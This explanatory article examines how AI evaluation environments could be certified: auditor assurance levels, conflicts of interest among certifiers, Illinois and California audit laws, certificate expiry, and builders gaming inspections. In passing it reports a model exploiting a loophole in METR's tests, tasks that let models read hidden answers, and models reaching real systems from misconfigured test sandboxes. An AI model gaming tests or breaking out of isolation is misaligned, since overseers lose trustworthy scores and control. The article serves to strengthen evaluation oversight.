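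At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations. This can reveal whether the company ran them as described and whether it selected favourable results. It won't reveal a faulty grader if the rerun uses the same one. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to protect construct validity and to set their own criteria, so a thorough audit could include inspecting the environments, but readers can't tell from the assurance level alone whether the auditors inspected them.

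They prefer to audit the whole company because a true finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. A company may control its main product well while its staff use an internal version with more permissions. A certificate for an environment has the same limitation, since even a valid score for the public product would not apply to the internal version.

### Four possible certifiers

Each of the likely certifiers has an advantage that the others lack.

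| Certifier | Access | Competence | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, model internals and its own transcripts | Knows its models and harness best | Gains from high scores and from blaming failures on the tasks |
| Benchmark author | Private tasks, answer keys and the history of how they were made | Knows the tasks best, but may repeat its own mistakes | Loses standing if the benchmark is faulty |
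| Paid evaluator | Whatever the contract allows | Can specialise and compare many environments | Wants the next contract |
| Public institute | Whatever developers offer or the law compels | Depends on its staff and budget | Takes no fee from developers, but may depend on their goodwill or face political pressure |

An audit can be useful even when the auditor has a conflict of interest. OpenAI exposed faults in benchmarks it had recommended, and Epoch AI exposed faults in its own benchmark, FrontierMath. But Epoch at first badly underestimated FrontierMath's errors, and outsiders could hardly challenge its estimate while most of the math problems were private.

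Outside evaluators sometimes need the developer's permission to publish, as METR did for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California's legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a less restrictive arrangement that Anthropic has proposed. Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer and would see its unredacted risk report and its most capable models. They would have to keep trade secrets and security matters confidential, but could otherwise publish their criticisms, including of how the developer behaved during the review.

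Auditors barred from having financial interests in the companies they audit would still want repeat business. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Suppose that each certifier has a 10% chance of passing a certain faulty environment. A company that approaches five of them, and publishes only a favourable result, has a chance of

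$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

of getting a certificate, if the certifiers' mistakes are independent. Certifiers could counter this by registering every inspection before it begins and publishing the outcome either way.

The best arrangement would probably divide the work among several parties. The developer would search its training data, because nobody else has all of it, and the benchmark author would supply the answer keys and a record of changes. An independent evaluator would then check the work of both and run its own tests. A public institute could keep a private set of faulty and sound environments and use it to test the evaluators. This would measure how often an evaluator misses a planted fault, though it would not supply the missing reference standard for models.

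Someone also has to oversee the certifiers. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US companies. The new body would need government approval for its standards and could take away an auditor's accreditation.

### What the audit laws cover

US states have begun to create demand for AI audits, though not for certified environments. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it at the time as the only US AI law that requires third-party audits.

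The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with this part of the law.

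The auditor must have worked with experts in the safety of such models and must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but not on terms that depend on the result. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

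The audit clause doesn't address whether the developer's tests are valid, so an auditor could find that a developer had followed its framework exactly even if its test harness hid the dangerous abilities being tested for. However, the law requires the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. If a developer committed in that description to using only certified environments, the auditor would have to check whether it had done so.

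California took a different approach with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, CIO Dive reports. The first lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set the application requirements and criteria. Applicants will have to list the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use.

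That list is the closest any of these laws comes to addressing the validity of test environments. The agency could ask applicants for evidence that their benchmarks support the conclusions they draw, but the law doesn't require this. It also doesn't require any company to be audited. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

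An earlier version of the bill would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified, unless the other side proved otherwise. That would have made certificates far more valuable to developers and made lenient certifiers more attractive.

The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that companies need in order to comply with state law. The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions a ban on auditors seeking a job with the audited company during the audit, but no rule on test environments. An earlier version would have extended the ban to 12 months after the audit, but the summary of the final law omits this.

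BSA, a software industry group, called the plan for designated auditors premature because California had not decided which uses of AI need an audit or what the audit should evaluate. This objection has some force for test environments, since auditors have no agreed standard to apply to them. But designated organisations will have to report their methods to the state every year, which could help others compare the methods and agree on a standard.

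Other governments are considering similar schemes. DLA Piper reports that a draft federal bill would require licensed organisations to audit the largest developers, and that Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

### When should a certificate end?

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of those conditions is no longer met. For an evaluation environment, at least five kinds of change should cause a finding to lapse.

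| Change | Claim in doubt | Check before renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes the tasks or answers | That later models solved the tasks unaided | Compare scores on matched new tasks |
| The evaluator changes the harness or grader | That new scores are comparable with old ones | Run the same models in both versions, and repeat the tests with prepared solutions |
| A new model appears | That the environment treats it like the models already tested | Run it in several harnesses and read its transcripts |
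| Models gain abilities the environment was not built for | That the barriers hold and the tasks are still hard enough | Attack the barriers, and look for scores near the maximum |
| An outside website or service changes | That the tasks are still possible | Rerun the reference solutions |

A change may affect only some of the claims a certificate covers. Suppose someone leaks a benchmark's tasks in June. A model that finished training in March could not have trained on the leaked copy, so its score stands if it also had no way to look up the answers during the test. A model that finished training in September could have trained on it, so the certificate should end for that model and continue for the first.

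A new model does not invalidate earlier results, but it may expose a fault that was there all along, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. If a new model finds a loophole, the certifier should check whether earlier models used it too. A certificate that was wrong from the start is more like a recalled product than an expired one. If the fault arose later, for instance through a change to the grader, scores from before the change are unaffected.

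An environment can also become unsuitable when models score too high on it. Claude Opus 5 scores 97% on SWE-bench Verified, so certifying that benchmark for ranking the leading models would have little value even if every test were perfect.

How long a certificate lasts depends on how often such changes occur. If they arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* per year, the chance that none has occurred after *t* years is

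$$P(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

With four relevant changes a year, a certificate has less than a 2% chance of still being accurate after 12 months. To keep that chance at 90% or more, the certifier would have to inspect again about every 10 days (−ln(0.9)/4 years). Weather services can update their site classes every five years because a site's surroundings usually change slowly. A full inspection every 10 days would be far too expensive at the audit prices that Brundage and colleagues estimate.

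A fixed expiry date can therefore only be a backstop. The evaluator should have to report every relevant change, and software can detect some changes automatically. The certifier could compute a fingerprint of the tasks, harness and grader, much as the double-blind test did for the software in its enclave. Evaluators would publish the fingerprint with each score so that readers could check it against the certified version. The fingerprint would not reveal leaked tasks, changes to outside websites or undisclosed updates by the model's host, so someone would have to monitor for these separately.

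Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mix for companies. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as management once or twice a year, review new releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously.

### Building to pass the inspection

If certificates become valuable, people will build environments to get them. A builder who knows the checklist can satisfy every item on it and neglect everything else. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team with a month left before release will usually spend it on the faults an inspector will look for.

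Some existing schemes would be easy to satisfy in this way, because they accept developers' statements without proof or count a serious loophole as just one item among many. More detailed checklists would help only until builders adapted to them.

Inspectors can respond by keeping some of their checks secret and choosing them afresh each time. If 82 of 500 tasks are faulty, as in SWE-bench Verified, a random sample of 20 has about a 97% chance of including at least one faulty task. If the inspector recognises only half of the faults, the chance of finding at least one is still about 82%. The builder can prepare for this only by making most of the tasks sound.

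Random checks are poor at finding a serious fault in a single task. If one of the 500 tasks lets the model read the answers, a sample of 20 will include that task 4% of the time. An inspector has to search for such loopholes deliberately, for instance with a program that tries to open the hidden tests in every task.

Another way to cheat is to submit a clean environment for inspection and use a different one for the published scores. To catch this, an inspector could pick published results at random, ask for the complete records and rerun part of the test. At AAL-2, auditors already have to confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. If an evaluator refuses access without a good reason, the certifier should count the refusal against it, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for company audits.

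Inspection is just as necessary when everyone is honest, because an evaluator can sincerely declare that an environment is isolated and be wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests.

An inspector should therefore test the isolation from inside. One way is to set up a harmless server outside the environment and run a program inside it that tries to contact the server by every route open to the model, including the tools for installing software. The attempts should fail, and the monitoring at the boundary should record each one. If the monitoring misses a planned attempt, an empty log from a real test is no evidence that the model stayed inside. Because a single wrong setting can open a route, the evaluator should repeat this check before each series of runs, and the certificate should apply only to runs that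 follow a successful check.
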